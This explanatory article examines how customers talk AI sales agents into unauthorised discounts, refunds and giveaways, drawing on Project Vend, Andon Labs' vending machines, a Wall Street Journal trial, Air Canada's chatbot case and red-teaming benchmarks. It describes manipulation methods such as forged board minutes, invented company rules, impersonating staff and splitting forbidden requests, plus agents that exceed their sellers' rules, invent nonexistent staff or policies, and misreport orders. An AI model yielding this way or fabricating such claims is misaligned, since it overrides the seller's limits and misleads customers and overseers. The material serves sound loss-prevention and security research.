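# How AI sales agents are talked into discounts and refunds, and what research on retail losses suggests about preventing it

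## What is concession creep, and what do shops mean by shrink?

An AI sales agent is software that deals with customers for a seller. It quotes prices, takes orders and answers complaints, and some agents can also grant refunds. Because customers write to it in ordinary language, they can bargain with it. Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $100, and its written instructions to the agent allow no discounts. A customer writes that she is furnishing her first flat and asks for a small discount. The agent agrees to 10%. The next day a second customer writes that his neighbour paid $90 for the same lamp. He wants the same price, and free delivery because he is buying two. The agent agrees again.

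The lamp example is invented, but the same pattern appeared in 2025 when Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Customers used discounts that others had won to bring down their own quotes.

A *concession* is anything of value that a customer receives beyond the standard terms: a discount, a free item, a refund, a credit, or the promise of one. The seller is the *principal*, the term in economics and law for the party on whose behalf an agent acts. A concession is *unauthorised* when the principal's rules did not allow the agent to make it. *Concession creep* is the growth of concessions in size or number as customers keep pressing and earlier concessions become precedents. For example, the second lamp buyer got more than the first, partly because the first buyer's concession served as a precedent.

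A promotion, a one-off error or a software exploit can also take $10 off the same lamp. In a spring promotion, the seller has chosen the amount, the dates and the products. A one-off error involves no bargaining. Adrian Beck (2016), a criminologist at the University of Leicester, mentions in *Total Retail Loss* a British co-operative that introduced a 20% discount in all its stores by mistake. In a software exploit, the customer uses a flaw in the code instead of persuading anyone, for instance by entering a single-use voucher twice, and fixing the code prevents it from happening again. Concession creep happens through conversation, and each step can look like decent customer service.

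These categories overlap somewhat. A mistaken discount becomes a precedent once customers start citing it, and someone who poses as the shop's manager deceives the model without changing the code.

### How a sales agent works

An AI sales agent runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The seller writes instructions that set out the job, the prices and the rules. When a customer sends a message, the surrounding software gives the model those instructions, the conversation so far and any relevant stored notes. All of this has to fit in the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper a tool for keeping notes because the full history of the shop would have overflowed the window. The model usually has no other memory of past customers, so an old discount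 reaches it through the notes, an earlier message still in the window, or the next customer's claim about it.

The model acts through *tools*, programs it can call by writing a request in a fixed format. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result. One tool might look up stock, another might change a price at the checkout, and another might refund a card payment. Anthropic's agent could search the web, request restocking by email, talk to customers over the messaging service Slack and change prices on the shop's self-checkout.

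An agent can therefore write things that its tools don't carry out. It can tell a customer that a $40 refund is on its way when it has no refund tool, or has one and never called it. No money has moved, but the promise is itself a concession. If the refund tool accepts any amount, an instruction never to refund more than $50 is just more text in the context window, alongside the customer's pleas, and the tool won't enforce it. A tool that rejects anything above $50 won't make a larger single payment whatever the customer or agent writes, though the agent may still promise one.

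### What a discount costs

Say the shop paid $70 for the lamp. At the full price of $100, it makes $30 profit before rent and wages. A 10 per cent discount lowers the price to $90 and the profit to $20, a third less. To make the same total profit, the shop must sell 50 per cent more lamps, because 150 lamps at $20 profit each earn the same $3,000 as 100 lamps at $30 each. In general, if *m* is the margin and *d* the discount, both as shares of the full price, the number of lamps sold must rise by a fraction *d* ÷ (*m* − *d*).

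| Discount on a $100 lamp that cost $70 | Profit per lamp | Extra sales needed to earn the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | 20% |
| 10% | $20 | 50% |
| 15% | $15 | 100% |
| 20% | $10 | 200% |
| 25% | $5 | 500% |
| 30% | $0 | no volume is enough |

Each step down the table costs the shop another $5 a lamp, but the extra sales needed to make up for it grow by more each time. The table also assumes that every buyer gets the discount. If only one in ten gets 10% off, average profit falls from $30 to $29 and sales need to rise by about 3.4%, which a seller could easily overlook or even consider good value. Creep hurts a shop by moving it from there towards the lower rows, as more customers ask for discounts and ask for bigger ones.

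Giving a lamp away costs the shop even more. It loses $70, which is more than its profit on two lamps sold at full price. The shop loses the same amount when it gives a full refund to a customer who keeps the lamp, because it returns the $100 and doesn't get the lamp back.

### Shrink and its parts

Shops call their unexplained losses *shrink*, short for "shrinkage", a term that Beck's review of the literature traces to the British co-operative movement of the 1860s. Shrink is the gap between the stock or revenue a shop should have and what it has, as a result of theft, fraud and error. Shops usually measure it with a stocktake, and the trade news site Retail Dive describes it as a mismatch between the inventory on hand and the inventory in the records.

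Suppose the shop received 1,000 lamps and its tills recorded 900 sales. There should be 100 left, but the staff count 85. The 15 missing lamps are worth $1,500 at the selling price, or 1.7% of the $90,000 in sales. At cost they are worth $1,050, or 1.2% of sales. Retailers use both figures, and Beck found no agreement among them about which is right.

Retailers usually divide shrink into four parts: theft by outsiders, theft by employees, process error (wrong prices, miscounts, unrecorded damage) and fraud by suppliers, such as billing for a full delivery but sending less. The National Retail Federation, the largest American retail trade group, surveyed loss-prevention executives for its *Retail Security Survey* (2023). They attributed 36% of shrink to outside theft, 29% to employees and 27% to process failures and errors. Most of the rest was unknown. Suppliers had no separate category and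 were counted under "other", at 1%. In the 26th edition of the federation's *National Retail Security Survey*, six years earlier, supplier fraud or error accounted for 5.4%.

The 2023 glossary lists giving discounted or free merchandise to people who do not work for the shop as a form of employee theft. Retailers call this *sweethearting* when a cashier does it for a friend. An AI agent's giveaway fits this category badly because the agent is not an employee. The nearest alternative category is process failure.

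Often, though, the giveaway would not count as shrink. If the agent sells a discounted lamp for $80 and the system records a sale at $80, the stocktake still matches the records, and the shop just earns less margin. A shop could therefore report falling shrink while its agent gave away more every month. Shops that keep their stock records in selling prices are a partial exception, because price changes introduce errors into their books.

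### Why an approved discount is not shrink

A ten-dollar discount reduces a shop's margin by the same amount whether it comes from a spring sale or an hour of pleading. Beck, who interviewed 100 senior executives at ten large American retailers, proposed a way to tell such cases apart. A *cost* makes some recognisable contribution to present or future income, while a *loss* makes none, and the business would only gain if it stopped. Shoplifting is a loss. A markdown is a cost because it helps sell stock that might otherwise bring in nothing, and compensating an unhappy shopper is a cost because the shopper may then come back. Beck's interviewees called such items "margin eroders". He leaves them out of his count of losses, but says a retailer may well want to know whether some stores give more discounts than others.

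In a later study of online selling for the ECR Group, an industry body that works on retail losses, Beck distinguished costs from losses more precisely. A voucher for a customer who dislikes a product's quality is still a cost, but a discount on top of a replacement for a missing parcel is a loss, because nobody would have offered the discount if the parcel had arrived.

This test depends on what a discount achieved, and people inside a business have reasons to describe that generously. One of Beck's interviewees treated the same spending as a cost while it stayed within budget and as a loss once it went over. Another tried to turn as many losses as possible into costs, because somebody else was then responsible for them. The test is even harder to apply to a sales agent, because the transcript will rarely show whether the customer would have bought without the discount. Ten dollars off may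 have earned the shop $20 if the customer was about to leave, but it earned nothing if the customer was ready to pay $100. It is much easier to establish whether the seller's rules permitted the discount, so authorisation is the more workable dividing line for AI sellers, even though some unauthorised concessions will turn out to have been good business.

Beck's wider scheme, Total Retail Loss, does have categories that can include such concessions. It replaces the four traditional parts of shrink with 33 categories across stores, supply chains, online selling and head office, and even counts regulatory fines. It also covers returns fraud, voucher abuse and discounts that staff or systems apply wrongly, which Beck values by the margin lost. Beck separates malicious from non-malicious losses, reasoning that a fix for an honest mistake tends to last, while people who profit from one weakness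 keep looking for another. An agent's unauthorised concession can belong to both groups, because the customer may be pressing for it deliberately while the agent gains nothing.

In a survey of nearly 100 retailers for the Retail Industry Leaders Association's *Total Retail Loss Report*, 89% had heard of the idea.

### How far to trust the industry totals

The best-known estimate of American retail shrink is $112.1 billion for 2022. The National Retail Federation calculated it by applying the average shrink rate in its survey, 1.6%, to all retail sales. The respondents covered 177 brands and 22% of those sales. Rounding the rate to one decimal place can alone move the total by about $3.5 billion either way. The total also rises when shoppers spend more, as KQED pointed out about the record sales of 2022. The rate itself stayed between 1.3% and 1.6% from 2016 to 2022.

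Shops differ in which losses they include in the shrink rate. In the 2023 survey, 78% of respondents left out goods lost in online selling, and 57% left out losses in the supply chain. Beck compared two food retailers, only one of which counted waste and damage as shrink, and found that the broader definition more than doubled the rate.

The breakdown of shrink by cause is even less reliable. A stocktake once or twice a year shows that fifteen lamps are missing, but almost never how they were lost. Surveys ask executives to divide the loss among causes, and Beck regards their answers as guesswork. Brand Elverston, a consultant with more than two decades in the field, told Retail Dive that no retailer truly has the item-level data for such a breakdown, and that some large chains skipped the question about shrink levels.

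Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 the federation withdrew its claim that organised crime accounted for nearly half of $94.5 billion in shrink, after Retail Dive had found mistakes in the data. The federation dropped its annual shrink survey the following year, and its 2026 report on retail crime gives no estimate of losses, according to Retail Dive (2026). Appriss Retail, which sells loss-prevention software, now puts shrink at $90 billion a year and attributes at least a fifth of it to false refunds, but it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The surveys support a rough estimate of shrink, between one and two per cent of sales at a typical chain, but cannot show that one cause outweighs another by a few points.

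### A measure for AI sellers

A seller with an AI agent can do better than this, because every concession passes through a conversation and usually a tool call, and software can record both. The simplest useful figure is a *leakage rate*:

leakage rate = value of unauthorised concessions ÷ sales in the same period

Leakage includes discounts at the amount taken off, refunds and credits at the amount paid, and free goods at cost. If an agent sells $50,000 of goods in a month, gives $600 in discounts its rules did not allow, and hands out free items that cost the shop $150, the leakage rate is $750 ÷ $50,000, or 1.5%. That is close to the average shrink rate in the 2023 survey. At a margin of about 30%, the $750 is roughly a twentieth of the month's gross profit.

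Creep is a rise in the rate over time, so a single month's rate can show leakage but not creep. To track creep, it helps to treat the rate as the share of sales on which the agent made an unauthorised concession, multiplied by the average size of those concessions relative to the average sale. Creep can raise either part. An agent that gives 5% off to one customer in twenty, month after month, is leaking at a steady rate. If it starts giving discounts to one customer in five, or the discount grows to 15%, either customers are building on what earlier customers won, or the seller has changed something and should find out what. The measure only works if the seller's rules clearly define what the agent is allowed to do. It also leaves out promises the seller hasn't yet paid for, so those need a separate tally.

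## What have AI sellers given away, and did the seller have to honour it?

AI sales agents have given away discount codes, snacks and a games console, and one agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The sellers avoided honouring the most expensive promises, usually by cancelling the orders before anything shipped, but sellers won't always be able to avoid paying. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's incorrect explanation of a discount.

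### Anthropic's office shop, spring 2025

Anthropic ran the shop in its San Francisco office as an experiment called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. Anthropic put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of stock and prices and nicknamed it Claudius. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, and its customers were Anthropic employees.

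When employees pressed for discounts over Slack, Claudius issued numerous codes, then let many other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Specialty metal items had become popular in the office after one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them questioned this when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The discount was in effect a general price cut. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and end the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, which an owner who stopped checking after the announcement would have missed.

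Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six-pack costs $15 online in the United States, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

Discounts were only part of the reason the shop lost money. Its net worth fell most steeply after Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it had quoted prices without checking the cost. That was a pricing mistake, not a concession. Anthropic's account gives no separate total for the discounts, so the shop's losses can't be used to calculate a leakage rate.

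### Andon Labs' vending machines, summer 2025

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines, run by six AI models, had served more than 500 people and taken over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. One common mistake was giving discounts despite explicit instructions not to.

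The most expensive episode began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" promotion in which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer asked whether he could get a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added one to his order for $1. Another customer, whom the report calls Mark, wanted nothing that was in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

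A third customer, "Ben", then asked for a thousand of those credits for $1,000. The agent first proposed $1,000 of credit. When Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it raised the credit to $50,000, the rate set by Mark's offer. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After it deducted another $13 for his Happy Hour orders, Ben had $48,987 left to spend and had handed over no money.

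After someone questioned whether the business could afford all this, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It put the cost of the goods at about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and still listed Ben's $1,000 as a cash injection. That cost is about 35 times the combined sales Andon Labs reported for all seven machines. Andon Labs did not lose that amount, because the figure was the agent's own tally of what it had promised, and the agent later cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

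Unlike Ben, who built on an earlier concession, other customers posed as someone who could have approved the price. The agents could see only the names of Slack users, so these customers set up profiles identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to complete every purchase.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, late 2025

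In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal agreed to host a machine of its own. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked it, described the next three weeks in an article that To Vima reprinted. The first version of the agent again ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

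Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages, it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last one day. Rob Barry, the newsroom's director of data journalism, then told it that it was breaking a company rule he had invented and demanded that it stop charging. The agent set every price to zero.

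Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and had an $80 limit per order. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so the limit can't have been absolute.

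After a week Anthropic brought in a second version, which ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and answered to another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. For a while Claudius turned down price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a PDF stating that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the Journal's employees. She also forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve things and temporarily stopped all selling for profit. Claudius told Seymour, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour accepted the board's decision, which made everything free again.

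The machine ran on an honour system, with no locks or sensors, so customers could take the free goods at once. Andon Labs had been able to cancel the Happy Hour orders, but it could not recover snacks that had already been eaten. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's models, told Stern that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the models available to ordinary Claude users. The result may therefore overstate how easily a standard Claude model of that time would have given in.

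### Andon Market and Fortune, 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs announced Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco. The company had signed a three-year lease and told its agent, Luna, to do whatever it wanted with the space and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and a faster Google model for speech. A customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, and Luna negotiated a deal that gave him a free sweatshirt. PYMNTS reports that Luna declined when an NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle.

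The sweatshirt was a concession, but it is hard to call it unauthorised, because Luna had almost complete discretion and a shop might sensibly swap a sweatshirt for publicity. The refusal is encouraging for the owner, but two decisions are too few to show whether Luna was applying a rule. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC News that the earlier vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna better understands how much money it has.

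Andon Labs then tried an agent called Vendo on about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune, before a conference the magazine held in June 2026. Vendo's task was to obtain items for attendees. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the staff immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to supply edible insects, firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a letter that one editor had used Claude to forge on the hotel's letterhead, which named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved.

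The forged letter resembles the Journal's forged board papers, which had worked about six months earlier. But the reported attempts at Fortune were mostly about goods that Vendo shouldn't supply, and models have long been firmer about those than about money. In the spring of 2025, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items while it was giving away tungsten cubes. Lichtenberg describes no attempt to talk Vendo into a discount and doesn't name its model. Vendo also had trouble with ordinary work. When dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

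Petersson, who runs the company that builds these agents, told the magazine that after six months the machine in Anthropic's office was doing so well that it was becoming a bit boring. He also doubted that humans could do much better, but he gave no figures for discounts.

### A shop whose customer wasn't playing

Nearly all the customers so far were testing the agents or enjoying themselves. Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. On most days, Andon Labs saw several attempts to fool its agents at every site, and it concedes that this may make the trials less realistic. The Journal's reporters were working on a story. The trials show that someone who kept trying, or who lied well, could empty an AI-run shop in 2025, but not how often an ordinary shopper would try or how much a typical seller loses.

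A British case is closer to ordinary trade, though the evidence for it is thin. In February 2026, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the owner of a small online business asked for legal advice on Reddit. The business's chatbot helped people find their way around the website and could collect their orders and contact details. A customer talked it into a 25% discount, then kept negotiating until the discount reached 80%. The order came to about £8,000.

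Anastasia Hinojosa adds in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer spent about an hour on this before the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code because the chatbot had no power to issue one. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code wasn't valid. According to dev.ua, the customer threatened to sue.

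If £8,000 was the full price, the customer expected to pay £1,600. At the lamp shop's margin of 30%, the goods would have cost the seller £5,600, so the sale would have lost £4,000. The only evidence for this is the owner's own post. If it is accurate, this is concession creep in a real shop, because the customer used the first 25% discount as a starting point for a larger one. The checkout stopped the discount from going through automatically, but the customer still threatened to sue over the promise.

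### Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with this rule. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

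The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as *negligent misrepresentation*, a civil wrong that a business commits when it carelessly gives someone false information. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- What the chatbot wrote was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada had been negligent in letting it appear.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
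- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, and the airline responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed to the correct information on the linked page. Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to think one part of the website more trustworthy than another.

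He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, while the tribunal worked from C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

The decision is narrow, although it is often cited as the leading case on AI chatbots. It came from a small-claims tribunal, which doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also argued its side poorly. It relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never produced them, and it disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that the chatbot may have been an older kind that matches keywords to scripted answers, in which case the cause could have been an outdated script. Moffatt had asked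 an honest question, so the tribunal didn't have to decide what happens when a customer argues with the software for an hour.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, an overview from July 2026, stretches the ruling. It concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model tells customers about prices and refunds, but the only court or tribunal ruling it describes is Moffatt's. Its other main example never reached a court. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. The rule didn't exist, and a co-founder soon corrected the mistake on Reddit. Withdrawing an invented restriction costs a seller little because customers are glad to see it go, whereas a customer can be left out of pocket when a seller withdraws an invented discount. Since May 2025, the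 insurance market Lloyd's of London has offered cover for claims by customers harmed by a faulty AI product.

### Apparent authority

Moffatt won compensation for relying on bad information. A customer who wants the bargain itself, such as the lamp at $90, would usually argue from the law of agency instead. A principal gives an agent *actual authority* by telling it what it may do. An agent has *apparent authority* when the principal's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that the agent has a certain power. If the agent then uses that power, the deal binds the principal, even if the principal had privately forbidden it.

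Suppose the lamp shop privately tells a clerk never to give discounts, but the clerk, standing at the till in the shop's uniform, sells a $100 lamp for $90. Clerks often have some freedom over prices, and the customer can't know that this one doesn't. The shop can discipline the clerk, but it probably can't demand the other $10 from the customer.

Customers can't see a seller's instructions to its AI agent. They see a chat window on the shop's own website, under the shop's name, where the agent quotes prices and answers complaints. A line in the context window that forbids discounts limits the agent's actual authority, but it doesn't change how the agent appears to customers.

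Hinojosa argues that courts should apply apparent authority to chatbots because the seller chose to use the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, while the customer can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. One objection is that the risk of liability will make companies slow to adopt AI. She replies that it will push them towards clearer limits and human review, and that the law shouldn't subsidise technology whose costs fall on customers. Her argument appeared in a university law journal, and no court in the cases described here has adopted it. Courts might also hesitate to call software a legal agent, since legal agents have traditionally been people or companies. Hinojosa thinks the existing doctrine can cover chatbots without treating AI as a legal person. The tribunal in Moffatt avoided the problem by treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own.

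The seller can owe different amounts under the two kinds of claim. A misrepresentation claim compensates a customer for a loss, so it is worth almost nothing to someone who was promised 10% off the lamp but hasn't yet bought it. Under apparent authority, there may be a contract that lets the customer insist on the lamp at $90 or on the $10 difference. A claim to a free item is usually weaker, because English and American courts don't generally enforce a promise to give something for nothing. Luna's customer would have had a better claim to the sweatshirt because he had offered a video in exchange.

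Apparent authority also has to come from something the principal (here the seller) did, which helps sellers because an agent can't create it just by claiming it. One of Andon Labs' agents, running on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, told an employee that a pricing team reviewed every price change. When he asked for names, it invented four people, one of them a compliance officer. A customer who relied only on such a story would have trouble showing that the seller had led them to believe it. A court might still reason that the seller put the agent in a position where customers would naturally believe it.

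The customer's belief must also be reasonable. A shopper who reads "I can't offer discounts" five times and gets one on the sixth attempt has been warned that it may not be valid. The British customer had a further warning when the checkout refused the code. Someone who forges board minutes or poses as an employee would find it hard to claim they were misled about who was in charge.

### Prices too good to believe

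In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe SUV for $1. A user had tricked it into the deal, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. Such a buyer would struggle to enforce the deal, even if the chatbot appeared to have authority over prices. In common-law countries, a customer generally can't hold a seller to an offer when the customer knew, or must have known, that its terms were a mistake.

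A well-known English example is *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, from 1939. A firm had discussed selling hare skins at a price per piece, then mistakenly offered them at a price per pound. There are about three skins to a pound, so this cut the price to roughly a third. The buyer accepted and sued when the firm refused to deliver. He lost because the court found that he must have realised the offer was a mistake.

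A Cybertruck for $1 and $50 of credit for $1 are easy cases under this rule. The British shop's 80% discount is harder. Shops sometimes take 80% off in a clearance, but this customer knew the figure came from an hour of haggling with a chatbot. A 10% discount on a lamp looks normal, so no customer would suspect a mistake, and a court would have little reason to find one.

The rule therefore protects sellers best against the promises that make the news, because small concessions, the kind that spread from customer to customer, are believable enough to be binding. If an agent wrongly gives 500 buyers 10% off a $100 lamp, the shop loses $5,000 and has no realistic way to recover it.

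### The Hangzhou ruling and a car dealer's change of mind

A Chinese court has taken a much stricter view of what customers may believe. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose AI chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he challenged it, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim.

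Lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons set out the court's reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Under Chinese law an AI system isn't a legal subject, so it can't make a binding promise. The court also couldn't treat the promise as the company's, because nothing showed that the company had used the chatbot to express an intention to pay compensation. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reports that the court also noted that the company had never authorised the system to speak for it in this way. The user couldn't reasonably rely on the promise either, because the output of such systems is so uncertain. The company had warned prominently on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface that the content might be inaccurate.

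The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers date the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

The Hangzhou ruling let a company disown what its chatbot promised, and Moffatt did not, but the two chatbots had different purposes. The Hangzhou company offered the public a tool for answering questions and drafting text, and the promise of compensation had nothing to do with a sale. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own fares. An AI sales agent is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot. If the agent's job is to quote prices, the seller will find it hard to argue that nobody should take those prices seriously. The Hangzhou court gave weight to clear warnings, so a notice inside the chat might help a seller, such as one saying that a discount counts only if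 it appears at the checkout. However, Hinojosa thinks courts should give little weight to boilerplate disclaimers when the chatbot speaks in the seller's name.

In September 2026, an American appeals court held that a person who directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected website is the one responsible for the access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). The case involved no discount or refund. The ruling fits the broader idea that whoever puts an agent to work is responsible for what it does, but it doesn't settle which of an agent's promises bind a seller.

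Publicity can settle a dispute before it reaches court. In June 2026 Zack Giacomelli was considering selling his car back to BMW Toronto, the dealer he had bought it from. An AI chatbot texting as "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offered him $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. He asked for $28,500 to see what would happen. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that the team would consider it, and proposed to "lock in" the deal that afternoon. A sales representative then phoned to explain that Quinn was a chatbot that had made a mistake, and that the real offer was $20,000.

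The dealer's sales manager told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that an employee had miscommunicated, so the chatbot treated the loan balance as the dealer's offer. It was only supposed to relay offers that people had made. Giacomelli hadn't tricked the chatbot, and pressure didn't cause the error. He would have had a good argument for apparent authority, because the dealer had let the chatbot text him under a human name about the price of his car. The dealer would also have found it hard to argue that the mistake was obvious, because the figure was believable. No court had to decide, because the dealer agreed to pay the original $27,162.79 after CBC contacted it, as Jalopnik reports. The dealer said that from then on only human employees would present buy-back offers, and that it would tell customers clearly when they were dealing with AI.

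## How often do models give in under controlled tests?

AI models that haggle over a price rarely go below a minimum stated as a number in their instructions. Models that handle refunds and cancellations break their written rules much more often, in some tests most of the time.

The incidents at Anthropic, the Wall Street Journal and elsewhere don't show how often models give in, because nobody counted the customers who tried and failed. In controlled tests, researchers write a policy, put the same requests to several models and record how often each one gives in. In some tests, a customer asks a service agent for something the policy forbids. In others, a buyer model and a seller model bargain over a price.

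### One message, one reply

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, put together 100 messages from customers who want something the company doesn't owe them. The messages cover ten kinds of service, from airline support to second-hand marketplaces. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 each answered all 100. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the customer, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

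Airline agents gave in about 56% of the time and hotel front-desk agents about 28%. The rates for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline were between 13% and 17%. The lowest rates, 2% to 6%, were in housing, healthcare and second-hand goods. The test used 100 messages across ten domains, or roughly ten per domain, so the airline result may reflect the wording of those ten messages as much as anything about airlines.

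Zhang also compared the models after adjusting for the domain and the strictness of the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 gave in 6.5% of the time, GPT-4o 8.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14%, GPT-5 22.5% and DeepSeek v3.2 26.5%. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o but gave in more than twice as often, so a seller can't assume an upgrade will make its agent less likely to give in.

Breaking a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts worked best, at about 26%. Open attempts to override the agent's instructions did worst, at about 10%.

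The agents had no tools, and each conversation ended after the first reply, so a "success" was only a promise. The test can't show whether the agent would have called a refund tool, or whether one that refused once would have refused again.

### Customers who have read the policy

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, gave the agents working tools and a much better-prepared customer. Their IBM system, CRAFT, uses several language models to play one customer. The first finds the parts of the seller's policy that block the request. Two more plan the approach, choosing a false premise for the agent to accept and listing facts to withhold. The last talks to the agent for up to 30 turns.

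The team adapted τ-bench, an existing set of customer-service tasks. They used 20 airline requests and 30 retail requests that broke the rules, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify, and CRAFT tried each one four times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action; promising to do it didn't count.

On the airline tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o carried out the forbidden action in 70% of attempts. Simpler pressure worked less often, with emotional appeals succeeding 50% of the time and plain insistence 47.5%. But even an ordinary simulated customer, who asked for the forbidden action without any plan, succeeded 42.5% of the time.

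Some of that 42.5% may be error rather than persuasion. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) counts a breach as persuasion only if it gives the customer what the policy forbids and comes after the customer has pleaded, argued or pressed. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking at the first request has made an error. The seller loses the same amount either way, but a firmer agent would prevent only the losses caused by persuasion.

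The table gives CRAFT's results on the airline tasks, with GPT-4o holding the customer's side of the conversation.

| Model running the agent | Gave in on a single attempt | Gave in at least once in four attempts | Gave in on a single attempt, with the relevant rules repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 85% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 80% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 90% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 85% | 56% |
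| Qwen2.5 | 80% | 100% | 71% |

Repeated attempts matter because a real customer can close the chat and start again. If each attempt on GPT-4o had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴). The actual figure was 85%, so the agent refused all four times on three of the 20 requests.

The last column shows the best of three simple defences. Before each reply, the researchers put the rules relevant to the request back in front of the model. This roughly halved GPT-4o's rate but didn't help DeepSeek-V3, and across the five models the average fell by 17 points. Repeating the whole policy helped less, and telling the agent that the policy outranked the customer helped least. Even with the best defence, four attempts were enough to get the forbidden action on 76% of requests, averaged over the models. (Nakash and colleagues write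 that the figure is above 80%, but their own table averages 76%.)

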